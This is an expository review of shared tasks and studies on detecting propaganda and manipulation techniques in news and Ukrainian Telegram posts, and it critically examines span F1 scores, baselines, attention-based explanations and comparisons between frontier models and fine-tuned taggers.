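The ApplicaAI team was best at naming techniques, with an F1 of 0.62, which rose to 0.64 after the organisers fixed a bug in the scoring program. Because the systems received the correct spans, this score doesn't measure how well they would find and name techniques in an unmarked article. A simple classifier that used only the length of each span scored 0.25. ApplicaAI's F1 was 0.77 for loaded language, but 0.08 for the rare class that combined bandwagon appeals with comparisons to hated groups.

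In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) tested newer models on the same corpus and reported a record F1 of 0.636 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they asked each model which techniques occurred anywhere in an article, not which technique a given span used. Articles contain about 17 spans each, and a third of all spans are loaded language, so predicting that an article contains loaded language is usually correct. The reported record is also slightly lower than the corrected score from 2020.

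The rankings changed considerably on the new test articles. The team that led on the development articles, which everyone could use for practice, came 25th on the test. Da San Martino and colleagues suspect that this team had fitted its system too closely to the development articles.

Hitachi's system also made fewer false alarms and missed more on the test articles than on the development articles, where its precision was 0.42 and its recall 0.62. The second- and third-placed systems changed in the same way. A likely reason is that at least three further experts reviewed the test labels. The test articles contain about 4.4 marked spans per 1,000 characters, compared with 2.9 in the training articles. If the reviewers added phrases that the first annotators had overlooked, a tagger trained on the sparser labels would tend to overlook them too, and some detections that would have counted as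 false alarms under the first labels would count as correct.

### The Telegram data

*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition that used 9,557 posts from Ukrainian news and politics channels. The data came from Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian data journalism outlet. In *Carousel of Emotions*, its study of Telegram, Texty says it used 14 trained annotators, mainly journalists and analysts, and five reviewers who checked their work.

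The annotators looked for ten techniques. Several also appear in the news corpus, including loaded language, appeal to fear and the straw man. Others suit wartime Telegram better, such as "euphoria", which uses a happy event to boost morale. Cherry picking, the selective use of facts, is close to card stacking, which was left out of the news corpus because judging it would have required outside sources. Kyslyi and colleagues don't say whether the Telegram annotators looked up what a post had omitted.

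The organisers define manipulation as the use of rhetorical or stylistic techniques to influence an audience without clear factual support. This is broader than the earlier definitions because the text doesn't have to exploit a bias or degrade anyone's decisions. Texty notes that some of the wording its model flags is justified, such as expressions of happiness about Olympic medals.

By this definition, 68% of the posts were manipulative (62% of those in Ukrainian and 76% of those in Russian). Loaded language appeared in 4,932 posts, about three quarters of the manipulative ones, while the straw man appeared in only 345.

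Teams trained their systems on 3,822 posts, and the organisers kept the other 5,735 for testing. Of the 22 teams that submitted results, 11 took part in finding spans, which meant marking manipulative text without naming the technique. In the other part, teams named the techniques in each post but didn't have to locate them. Under the rules that the participant CalBlanco reproduces in *UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*, the final systems should use only open-source models, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial models of the time.

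### The winning system and simpler taggers

*Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won both parts. To find spans, the team started from Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Like most models that generate text, it processes tokens from left to right, so each token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. In the council sentence, it would have to judge "bleed" without using the later words "families dry". BERT and similar models use the context on both sides of each token, but they are much smaller.

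The team changed Gemma so that each token could also draw on the tokens after it. They then trained it to fill in hidden words in Ukrainian and Russian news, which taught it to use context on both sides. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the marked posts.

Letting Gemma read in both directions raised its F1 on the final test from 0.611 to 0.640. The same change raised the score of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.572 to 0.614. Combining several copies of the altered Gemma, each trained on a different part of the data, gave the winning score of 0.641. The far smaller mDeBERTa, which is designed to read in both directions, scored 0.612, about the same as the unaltered Gemma.

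The system also gave each character a yes-or-no label, instead of labeling tokens B, I or O. This suits the competition's scoring, which ignores how flagged characters are grouped into spans. The team tried a filter that passed only posts classified as manipulative to the tagger. The filter reduced false alarms on clean posts, but its mistakes carried over to the tagger and overall F1 fell.

The next two teams fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a model that covers about 100 languages. Rahman and Rahman (2025), in *Detecting Manipulation in Ukrainian Telegram*, used B, I and O labels, joined predicted spans that were only a few characters apart, and reached 0.605. Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025), in *Hidden Persuasion*, used yes-or-no labels and trained the model to name the techniques in the post at the same time. This second task raised F1 only from 0.586 to 0.599 on the full test set, so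 they suggest that the model without it may be the better choice in practice. Bazdyrev and colleagues found no benefit from a similar combination. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Framing the Language*, used Gemma 3 12B and came fourth.

| System | Model used for spans | Span F1 | Technique macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazdyrev and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, altered | 0.641 | 0.494 |
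| Rahman and Rahman | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.605 | 0.455 |
| Akhynko and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa | 0.600 | 0.470 |
| Khandoga and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 0.591 | 0.453 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | none | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The details of training can matter more than the choice of model. Rahman and Rahman also fine-tuned mDeBERTa but scored 0.537, while the winners scored 0.612 with the same model. That difference is about twice the gap between first and second place. Rahman and Rahman's version had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.46, so flagging more text might have narrowed the difference.

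### Naming techniques in posts

For the technique part, Bazdyrev and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B without changing how it processes text. They set a separate threshold for each technique, halfway between the threshold that gave the best F1 and the one at which the model flagged the technique as often as the annotators had. Their macro-F1 was 0.494, pulled down by the rare techniques.

Akhynko and colleagues report their system's F1 score for each technique. It was 0.78 for loaded language, 0.64 for appeals to abstract ideals such as freedom, and 0.22 for the bandwagon appeal. Loaded language appears in 52% of the test posts, so a rule that reported it in every post would score 0.68, only 0.10 below the system's score. The same rule for the bandwagon appeal would score only 0.08.

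The system scored 0.47 for cherry picking, compared with 0.24 for a baseline that always reports it. It worked only from the text, so it probably relied on how such posts are worded and not on information about what they had left out. It could easily miss a post that omits the same facts in neutral wording.

Bazdyrev and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to name the techniques without training examples. It scored 0.32, or 0.36 when it reasoned step by step first. Melnychuk (2025), in *Comparing Methods for Multi-Label Classification of Manipulation Techniques in Ukrainian Telegram Content*, got 0.32 to 0.36 from classifiers based on simple word counts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

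### What a span score of 0.64 means

The 0.64 is an F1 over characters, pooled across all the test posts. Kyslyi and colleagues call the measure token-level F1, but they define a token as a whole chunk of text corresponding to one span, which is hard to reconcile with that name. Akhynko and colleagues' formula counts characters. Rahman and Rahman's error counts confirm this, because they add up to about 3.38 million units, which matches 5,735 test posts of 590 characters each. A marked sentence of 100 characters therefore counts ten times as much as the word "disastrous". The 2020 measure gave each span equal weight, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.64 is not evidence that taggers improved.

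By Rahman and Rahman's counts, annotators had marked about 24% of the characters. A rule that marks everything therefore has a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 1, which gives the F1 of 0.39. Older methods scored only slightly higher. Rahman and Rahman's best word-count classifier reached 0.41, and their best small neural network reached 0.43.

Some of the difference between 0.39 and 0.64 could come from recognising manipulative posts, without finding the right words in them. If manipulative posts are about as long as the others, annotators marked roughly 36% of the text in them. A system that identified manipulative posts without error and marked each one in full would score about 0.53. No real system is that accurate, so the taggers must also be locating words to some extent, but 0.64 overstates how precisely they do it.

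Bazdyrev and colleagues report only F1 for their system. Rahman and Rahman's tagger had a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.65, so 44% of the characters it flagged were outside the annotators' spans, and it missed 35% of the characters inside them. Rahman and Rahman name misplaced boundaries as the most common error. In one example, the tagger split a span of 101 characters in two and lost seven characters. In another, it joined two spans and wrongly added three characters. Errors this small would hardly affect the score, so larger mistakes, such as missing a phrase or flagging a neutral one, must have lowered it most.

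It's unclear how many of these mistakes come from the tagger and how many from errors in the labels. Kyslyi and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. Bazdyrev and colleagues had three experts annotate a small sample again, and the experts disagreed, partly because the definitions of the techniques overlap. Bazdyrev and colleagues don't say how much the experts disagreed, but they suspect that such disagreement limits how high any system can score. The simulation by Richie and colleagues showed that disagreement does not set a fixed ceiling on scores, but noisy labels would still make the tagger look worse than it is.

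The way the organisers divided the data could inflate taggers' scores. They split the posts at random, keeping the mix of techniques the same, so the training and test sets can contain posts from the same channel about the same event. A tagger can then score higher because it has already seen a channel's favourite insults. Scores on the public third of the test data, which teams could check during the competition, correlated almost perfectly with those on the hidden two thirds (0.997), but both parts came from the same random split. Kyslyi and colleagues recommend that future tests use later posts from other channels. Scores would probably be lower on such tests, though nobody has measured by how much.

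Real channels also differ a lot in how much manipulation they contain. Texty trained a model on these posts, and it identified manipulative posts with an accuracy of 86% and a precision of 91%. This precision means that 9% of the posts the model flagged were harmless, not that the model misclassified only 9% of the harmless posts, as Texty interprets it. If 68% of the test posts were manipulative, the model flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless ones.

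Texty then ran the model on popular channels. It flagged 90% of posts from Rezident, a Russian channel that claims to be Ukrainian, about 45% from the news channel Trukha, and fewer than 2% from Ukraine's public broadcaster. The last figure is far below a fifth, so the false alarm rate depends on the source. The model flagged only 20% of posts from the channel of Strana.ua, a pro-Russian outlet that Ukraine blocks. Texty attributes this to some propagandists imitating the neutral language of a balanced news outlet, which a detector of emotive wording will mostly miss.

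### Training on machine-written posts

Khandoga and colleagues tried to enlarge the small training set with text from a language model, Google's Gemini 2. It wrote new posts based on war news, in the styles they had found in the data, and paraphrased the original posts while keeping the marked words. Both additions made their system worse at naming techniques. Macro-F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.36 with the new posts and to 0.35 with the paraphrases. Melnychuk also found that synthetic data made fine-tuned language models less accurate.

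Macro-F1 rose to 0.45 when Khandoga and colleagues trained on real news articles that their own system had labelled. Since a model produced these labels, the problem with the synthetic posts may have been their text rather than their labels. The team suspects that Gemini's posts lacked the slang of the war, such as the word for "meat" used to mean expendable soldiers. They did not check the quality of the posts, so the writing may also have been poor in other ways.

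These results suggest that the machine-written posts differed from human ones in ways that affect a tagger's performance. The team did not test how well a tagger trained on human posts works on machine-written ones, which someone monitoring a language model's output would need to know.

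## A 2024 study that reported high accuracy on single words

The best taggers in the two competitions scored 0.52 and 0.64 for finding spans. *Automated Token-Level Detection of Persuasive and Misleading Words in Text* (Nijodo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher scores for single words. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had an F1 of 86.5% for persuasive words, 79.1% for misleading words and 90.6% for neutral ones. The paper, a preprint from October 2024, omits most of what a reader would need to check these scores, and some of its numbers conflict.

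### How the method works

The team gathered 5,000 political speeches, marketing campaigns, editorials and social media posts from public datasets, and had 4,800 left after removing duplicates. They converted the text to lower case and deleted web links, some numbers and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). They reduced the remaining words to their base forms, so "promised" became "promise".

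The preprint describes four main signals for deciding whether a word is persuasive, misleading or neutral:

| Signal | What it measures | How the preprint uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | Emotional tone, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | As a sign of persuasive potential |
| Attention weight | How much the model draws on one token when it processes another | To pick out words for closer examination |
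| Surprisal | How improbable the model finds a word in its context | High values suggest a misleading word |
| Attribution | How much a word affects the model's output | To trace which words led to a result |

The method also flags words as potentially deceptive if they introduce uncertainty, exaggeration or factual distortion. Uncertainty is a poor sign of deception, because "the drug may help" is often more honest than "the drug helps".

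Nijodo and colleagues give no formula or threshold for turning these signals into a label. Most of their formulas describe standard parts of a language model. One defines a token's "final attention score" as a weighted sum of vectors. That sum is a vector, so it can't be the single number between 0 and 0.8 that they later plot as an attention score.

It's also unclear which model they used. OpenAI required developers to replace their older fine-tuned GPT-3 models by 4 January 2024, nine months before the preprint appeared, so "fine-tuned GPT-3" could refer to several models. Outside users normally couldn't see GPT-3's attention weights, and the preprint doesn't explain how the team obtained them.

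### What a reader needs and does not find

The most important omission is who labelled the words. The detector's precision for persuasive words was 88.3%, but this figure only measures agreement with the reference labels. That agreement would be impressive if trained annotators chose the labels, but if a program assigned them using sentiment scores, a detector that also uses sentiment scores would agree with them almost automatically.

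The same problem affects the study's finding that words with a sentiment score above 0.7 had an 88.3% chance of being classified as persuasive. Nijodo and colleagues present this as evidence that emotional tone matters in persuasion. But sentiment is one of the signals the method uses to find persuasive words, so the result may only describe how the classifier works.

The preprint doesn't include labelling rules or a figure for agreement between annotators. Even the professionals who annotated the Propaganda Techniques Corpus had low agreement when they worked alone. A score of 86.5% is possible despite such disagreement, but readers would need to know how the team got labels consistent enough to support it.

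The team also doesn't seem to have held out a test set. They evaluated the model on all 4,800 texts in the collection and don't say which texts they used for fine-tuning. If they used the same ones, the scores partly measure how well the model remembered its training data.

The preprint also lacks a baseline and doesn't report how common each class was. In the Telegram posts, annotators left about 76% of the text unmarked. If 76% of the words in this study were neutral, labeling every word neutral would give an F1 of 86% for that class, not far below the reported 90.6%.

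The study may have used written rules, several annotators and separate test texts without describing them. Without that information, readers can't repeat the test or tell what the scores measure.

### Deleted words and conflicting numbers

Cleaning the texts probably removed some of the words that determine whether a claim is misleading. Many standard lists of stop words include "not" and "no", and some include "may" and "might". The preprint doesn't name its list. With a list that includes all of these, the following sentences would become identical:

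- The drug reduced deaths.
- The drug did not reduce deaths.
- The drug may reduce deaths.

Sentences that deny, hedge or assert the claim that a drug reduces deaths can all become "drug reduce death". A detector that receives only these three words can't distinguish them. Reducing words to base forms can also turn "safer" into "safe", which is a different claim.

Stop words also affect how a model processes the rest of a sentence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced the prepositions before a target word. This lowered the target word's probability by an average of 0.088 in OPT-1.3B, a small model, and by less in GPT-2 and a small Llama model. Deleting words could distort GPT-3's surprisal scores in particular, because GPT-3 learned from ordinary sentences and may assign a low probability to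 a word in a list of base forms even when that word fits well in the full sentence.

Besides precision and recall, the results table gives an accuracy of 85.7% for persuasive words, 79.6% for misleading words and 90.1% for neutral words. It is unclear what these accuracy figures measure. If they were the share of each class that the detector labelled correctly, they would equal recall, but recall is 84.9%, 78.1% and 91.4%, respectively.

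The figures could instead be the accuracy of separate yes-or-no decisions, such as "persuasive or not". Precision, recall and accuracy would then determine how common each class was:

share of words in the class = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The denominator is the number of errors, both misses and false alarms, per word in the class. For persuasive words, the formula gives a share of 0.143 / 0.263, or 54% of all words. It gives 50% for misleading words and 52% for neutral ones, a total of 156%. Even if a word could be both persuasive and misleading, it could not be both persuasive and neutral, and those two shares alone add up to 106%. The accuracy column must therefore mean something else, which the preprint doesn't explain.

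The text and figures are also inconsistent about sentiment. Nijodo and colleagues write that misleading words tend to have negative sentiment, but their chart shows averages of 0.45 for political discourse, 0.37 for social media and 0.28 for media publications, which are all positive on the −1 to 1 scale they use elsewhere. The chart would fit the text if it used a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral, but nothing in the preprint indicates this.

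The results and discussion sections also conflict on rare words. In the results, words of medium frequency had the highest attention scores and rare words did not consistently score high, but the discussion describes less frequent words as attracting more attention. The abstract lists a word's position among the features that matter, but no experiment tests it. The preprint reports no results for surprisal either.

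Much of the cited literature is on other subjects. None of the 36 titles in the reference list mentions persuasion or propaganda. The study cites a paper on measuring the IQ of language models in Chinese as its source for using attention scores to trace influence through a text, and a paper on logographic writing systems as its source for detecting sentiment. These papers may contain relevant passages, but the list won't lead a reader to earlier work on the task, such as the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

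### What attention weights can show

A more basic problem is that the signals describe the model, and better documentation would not change that. When GPT-3 processes a token, it combines information from that token and the ones before it. Attention weights are the shares that each of these tokens gets, and they add up to 1. A large share does not necessarily mean that the word is important.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on several language tasks. Attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could produce the same prediction. In one example, a classifier judged a film review that praised "brilliant and moving performances" to be positive, and still did so after the researchers moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word.

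Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on correlations convincing. They objected to Jain and Wallace's second argument because it relied on changing the weights separately for each text, without changing the network that normally computes them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful even if it isn't the only one.

They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights could not differ as much as in the earlier experiment. They also gave the weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this model had an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones, so the original weights had picked out words that were useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention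 can provide a plausible explanation of a model's prediction, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the one true explanation.

Both sides have a point, but their main experiments used small networks with one attention layer. GPT-3 has dozens of layers, and large models often give a lot of attention to tokens that matter little. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard model directed an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token of the text.

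*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) explains why a large attention weight can have little effect. The model multiplies each weight by a vector that carries the token's information and adds up the results. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. If both vectors point in the same direction, the tokens contribute 0.08 and 0.40, so the second token supplies 83% of the result with a fifth of the attention. Vectors that point in opposite directions can also partly cancel out.

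The researchers tested four measures of importance on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They removed the contributions of the tokens that each measure ranked highest and checked how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention weights performed worst, and the measure that also accounted for the length and direction of the vectors performed best.

Some researchers still use attention as a partial explanation and check it directly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes from a legal case the sentences that received the most attention and tests whether the prediction changes. Nijodo and colleagues report no such check, and it would only have shown which words affected the model. A model may draw heavily on a person's name because it helps predict the next word, even if the name doesn't persuade or mislead anyone.

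### What surprisal and attribution can show

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Psychologists use surprisal to estimate how much effort a word takes to process, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) explains. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages. But a reader can slow down at an unfamiliar chemical name without coming to believe anything false.

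A model's predictions can also differ from a person's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the probabilities that small models gave to the next word with how often people suggested that word. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.43, while two of the models correlated with each other at 0.92. This gap may be partly because few people suggested the rarer words. A stronger model may not help, since *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes evidence that surprisal from stronger models matches human reading times less well.

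Unsurprising words can be false or misleading. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model could answer correctly but got wrong when they worded the prompt differently. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and the test. The earlier sentence about the shop's new manager also misleads without using unusual words. Surprisal is probably even less informative in text written by a language model, because models usually produce words to which they assign high probability.

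Attribution is more useful for explaining a detector's decision. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods, including occlusion, which hides a word and measures how the model's output changes. If hiding "reckless" lowers a detector's probability for "persuasive" from 0.9 to 0.3, the word had a large effect on that label. The label may still be wrong, in which case attribution identifies the cause of the mistake. The scores also depend on which output a researcher examines, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that they can vary greatly from one generated token to the next.

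None of these signals includes the facts a text describes or what readers believe after reading it. A detector can use the signals as clues, but measuring how well they work requires comparing them with independent labels.

### A checklist for accuracy claims

These questions apply to any study that reports high accuracy at finding persuasive or misleading words:

1. Who labelled the words, and what written rules did they follow?
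2. How often did annotators agree before they discussed their answers?
3. Did the researchers keep the test texts out of training and out of the choice of thresholds?
4. How common is each class, and what would a simple rule such as "flag everything" score?
5. Does the score count words, characters or whole spans?
6. Did the detector receive the full text, including negations, hedges and numbers?
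7. If the study claims to find misleading words, did anyone check the facts or what readers came to believe?

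## Frontier language models against trained taggers on Arabic and English news

General-purpose language models can mark persuasive words from instructions alone, but published tests have not yet shown that they can replace trained taggers. Kmainasi and colleagues compared both kinds of detector on ProBel, their Arabic and English collection from August 2026. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters matched the annotators' spans slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in English, and much better in Arabic. The comparison does not cover the stronger models that both companies have released since.

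### The ProBel collection

ProBel contains about 48,000 short texts, 26,637 in English and 21,097 in Arabic. The English texts are sentences from 347 news articles, mostly about events of late 2023 and early 2024. The Arabic texts are news paragraphs from 300 agencies and social media posts about the Israeli–Palestinian war. The 1,326 Arabic test texts are the news paragraphs on which Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam (2024) had tested GPT-4 in *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*

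Annotators marked spans and chose one of 23 techniques for each. All other labels are derived from these spans. A text uses a technique if it contains a span with that technique, and it counts as propaganda if it contains any span. By this rule, 64% of the Arabic texts and 28% of the English ones are propaganda. Propaganda texts average 3.0 spans in Arabic and 1.5 in English. Because propaganda is more common in the Arabic texts, a detector that is equally good in both languages is likely to score higher on them.

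### Two ways to write out a span

Unlike a tagger, a model that generates text has to point to words by writing something. In the sentence "The reckless driver blamed the council's reckless scheme", the first "reckless" is a plain description and the second is loaded language. ProBel's two formats mark the second one like this:

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Tagged copy | The reckless driver blamed the council's `<loaded>reckless</loaded>` scheme |
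| List of quotations | loaded language, "reckless", occurrence 2 |

The scoring program can still locate a tagged span when the model makes a copying error elsewhere in the text. It looks for the tagged words at the same position in the original, then at the nearest place where they occur. Dropping the apostrophe from "council's" outside the tags therefore doesn't prevent a match, but if the model corrects a typo inside the tags, the program finds no match and discards the span. Tags also can't represent spans that partly overlap, such as "reckless scheme" for one technique and "scheme will bleed families dry" for another.

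The list can represent overlapping spans, but each quotation has to match the original, and the model has to count occurrences correctly. If it writes "occurrence 1" in the example, the program marks the driver instead of the scheme, and a correct find counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

In a third format, the model gives the positions of the first and last characters, here 42 and 49. Hasanain and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which often quoted a suitable phrase but gave the wrong positions for it. They ignored the positions and assigned each quotation to the first place it occurred, which in the example would again be the driver.

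*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared these formats on tasks such as finding names and grammatical errors. It did not test propaganda, but the copying and counting problems are the same. Models tend to correct typos, capitals and even facts as they copy, and they have no direct access to character positions. Tags gave the most consistent results. In an artificial test with many repeated phrases, adding an occurrence number raised the F1 of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.49 to 0.87.

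Semin and colleagues also prevented copying errors by letting a model write only tokens that continue a passage of the original text when it is inside a quotation. This raised a Mistral model's F1 on grammatical errors from 0.16 to 0.23, although tags gave 0.31. The method requires control over how the model chooses each token, so it suits models that researchers run themselves. It can't help when a model accurately quotes the wrong phrase.

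Format had a large effect in ProBel. The 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to find spans in one language, scored 0.421 with tags and 0.374 with lists in Arabic, but 0.173 with tags and 0.255 with lists in English. Arabic spans are shorter and closer together, and Kmainasi and colleagues report that quotations fail to match the text more often in Arabic. The advantage of lists in English is harder to explain.

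### Span scores

The table gives the overlap-adjusted F1 for finding spans and naming their techniques. For systems that used both formats, it shows the better score.

| System | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole text as the most common technique | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 0.108 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples in the prompt | 0.142 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
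| GPT-5, written reasoning first | 0.180 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, written reasoning first | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| BERT tagger (AraBERT for Arabic) | 0.227 | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on spans | 0.255 | 0.421 |

In English, the fine-tuned model's lead depends on its output format. With tags, it would have scored below both GPT-5 and Gemini. The BERT tagger, a much smaller model from 2018, scored slightly higher than Gemini. The paper's significance tests cover only yes-or-no decisions, so these small gaps could be due to chance. In Arabic, the fine-tuned model scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5 with reasoning.

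The test also put the two commercial models at a disadvantage by asking them five questions in one prompt, including whether the text was propaganda, which techniques it used, and where the spans were. The open models got a separate prompt for each task. When Kmainasi and colleagues gave Qwen the combined prompt, its span score fell from 0.108 to 0.072 in English and from 0.093 to 0.035 in Arabic. A stronger model would probably lose less, but a gain of only 0.04 would let Gemini match the fine-tuned model in English.

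GPT-5 and Gemini also saw no examples of the annotators' work. Giving Qwen five similar Arabic examples more than doubled its score and brought it level with Gemini. This suggests that much of the difficulty is learning what these particular annotators mark, such as how much of a phrase to include and how strong a word must be. No model can learn such conventions from a list of definitions. The fine-tuned Arabic model learned from more than 18,000 texts, so a fairer comparison would give the frontier model at least a few examples.

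General-purpose models have improved on GPT-4's results from 2024. On the same Arabic paragraphs, Hasanain and colleagues measured 0.118 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for random spans. GPT-5's 0.218 is almost double GPT-4's score, though some of the increase may come from using occurrence numbers instead of always choosing the first match. GPT-4 scored 0.112 on English and French, but about 0.05 on German, Polish and Russian.

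A few other recent studies test general-purpose models on persuasion techniques, but they use older or smaller models or don't require them to mark spans. For example, *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports moderate results for models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on labeling whole sentences.

### Wrong, or different from the annotators

Some of a model's disagreements with the reference labels may come from annotators' mistakes. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked models' spans by hand for this in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. They asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to mark eighteen techniques in 100 articles from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

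The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had an F1 of 0.136, which rose to 0.343 when the researchers ignored the technique labels. Models often marked the same text as the corpus's annotators but labeled it as a different technique. The annotators seldom disagreed with each other in this way.

The models also differed in how much they marked. The annotators marked 14 spans per article, with an average length of 40 characters. GPT-4o marked two or three per article, with an average length of 91 characters, and Gemini marked 18 or 19.

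For the manual check, the researchers judged 108 of the models' spans without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 55 correct and 6 partly correct. Another 14 were persuasive but labeled with the wrong technique, and 31 were simply wrong. For o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, they accepted 15 of 18 spans, although its precision against the corpus labels was only 0.15.

This check suggests that F1 understates how many of a model's spans a reader would accept, which is plausible because annotators who worked alone on this corpus missed many spans that they later accepted in discussion. But 18 spans per model are too few to rank the models, and only one person judged each span. The sample also included one span per technique from each model, so rare techniques counted as much as loaded language. The check doesn't measure how many persuasive phrases the models missed.

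### From yes or no to exact words

Kmainasi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on all tasks and both languages. Its scores fall as the questions get more specific:

| Question | English | Simple rule, English | Arabic | Simple rule, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text propaganda? | 0.735 | 0.419 | 0.763 | 0.380 |
| Which of six groups of techniques does it use? | 0.410 | 0.196 | 0.682 | 0.558 |
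| Which of the 23 techniques does it use? | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.575 | 0.466 |
| Which words use which technique? | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.411 | 0.082 |

The simple rule always gives the most common answer, except in the last row, where it marks the whole text. Scores are macro-F1 in the first row, micro-F1 in the next two and overlap-adjusted F1 in the last.

Part of the fall in English comes from this change of measure. Most texts in the English collection are harmless, and the yes-or-no score gives a model credit for recognising them, while the other measures give none for leaving them unmarked. Still, a monitoring team that knows only the score of 0.735 could easily expect too much of the highlighting. The score of 0.241 is a better guide to how closely the highlighted words match the annotators' spans.

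In Arabic, the model scores 0.575 for naming techniques, compared with 0.466 for a rule that reports the most common technique for every text. Its span score is lower but much further above the simple rule for that task, so it is better evidence that the model has learned something about the wording.

Training on one task did not reliably help with another. An Arabic model trained only to label whole texts scored about 0.21 on marking spans, half the score of a model trained on spans. A model trained only on Arabic spans scored 0.485 on yes-or-no decisions, compared with 0.754 for one trained on those decisions. In principle, it could have made these decisions by checking whether it would mark any spans, but span training evidently did not teach it to.

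The commercial models did better at naming techniques than at finding spans. GPT-5 scored 0.276 and Gemini 0.284 at naming techniques in English, slightly above the model fine-tuned on all tasks, which scored 0.272. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to output only technique labels, and it scored higher than all three, at 0.392.

### Scores by technique

The scores for single techniques come from the model fine-tuned on all tasks. They measure whether the model named a technique that occurs somewhere in the text, not whether it found the words that use the technique. Hasanain and colleagues report 1,670 loaded-language spans in the Arabic test set, but Kmainasi and colleagues report 675 cases, so they must be counting texts that contain loaded language. Scores for finding the exact words are probably lower.

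For comparison, the table includes the F1 of a rule that labels every text as using the technique, calculated from the number of texts that use it.

| Technique | English F1 | Reporting it every time | Arabic F1 | Reporting it every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.440 | 0.20 | 0.798 | 0.67 |
| Name calling | 0.291 | 0.14 | 0.562 | 0.27 |
| Questioning someone's reputation | 0.115 | 0.04 | 0.521 | 0.14 |
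| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.272 | 0.21 |
| Doubt | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.07 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.121 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.03 |
| Blaming a single cause | 0.000 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.08 |

Half of the Arabic test texts contain loaded language, compared with 11% of the English ones, which explains much of the difference between the Arabic score of 0.798 and the English score of 0.440. The model beat the simple rule by a wider margin in English than in Arabic. For exaggeration in English, it did no better than reporting the technique every time. Recognising exaggeration often requires knowing the facts, since "the worst flood in a century" may be accurate.

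The model almost never recognised the rarest techniques. In English, 11 techniques occur in fewer than 20 test texts each, and it scored zero on 10 of them. In Arabic, it scored zero on 11 of 14. The straw man, for example, has only 19 training spans and 4 test spans in the Arabic news paragraphs.

Models without fine-tuning show a similar pattern when tested on whole articles. Creanga and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.94 for loaded language and 0.18 for the bandwagon appeal.

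### Training in one language and testing in another

Training only on English made the model worse at Arabic than no training at all:

| Training | English spans, tags | English spans, list | Arabic spans, tags | Arabic spans, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| English only | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.004 | 0.041 |
| Arabic only | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.408 | 0.364 |
| Both | 0.189 | 0.241 | 0.411 | 0.362 |

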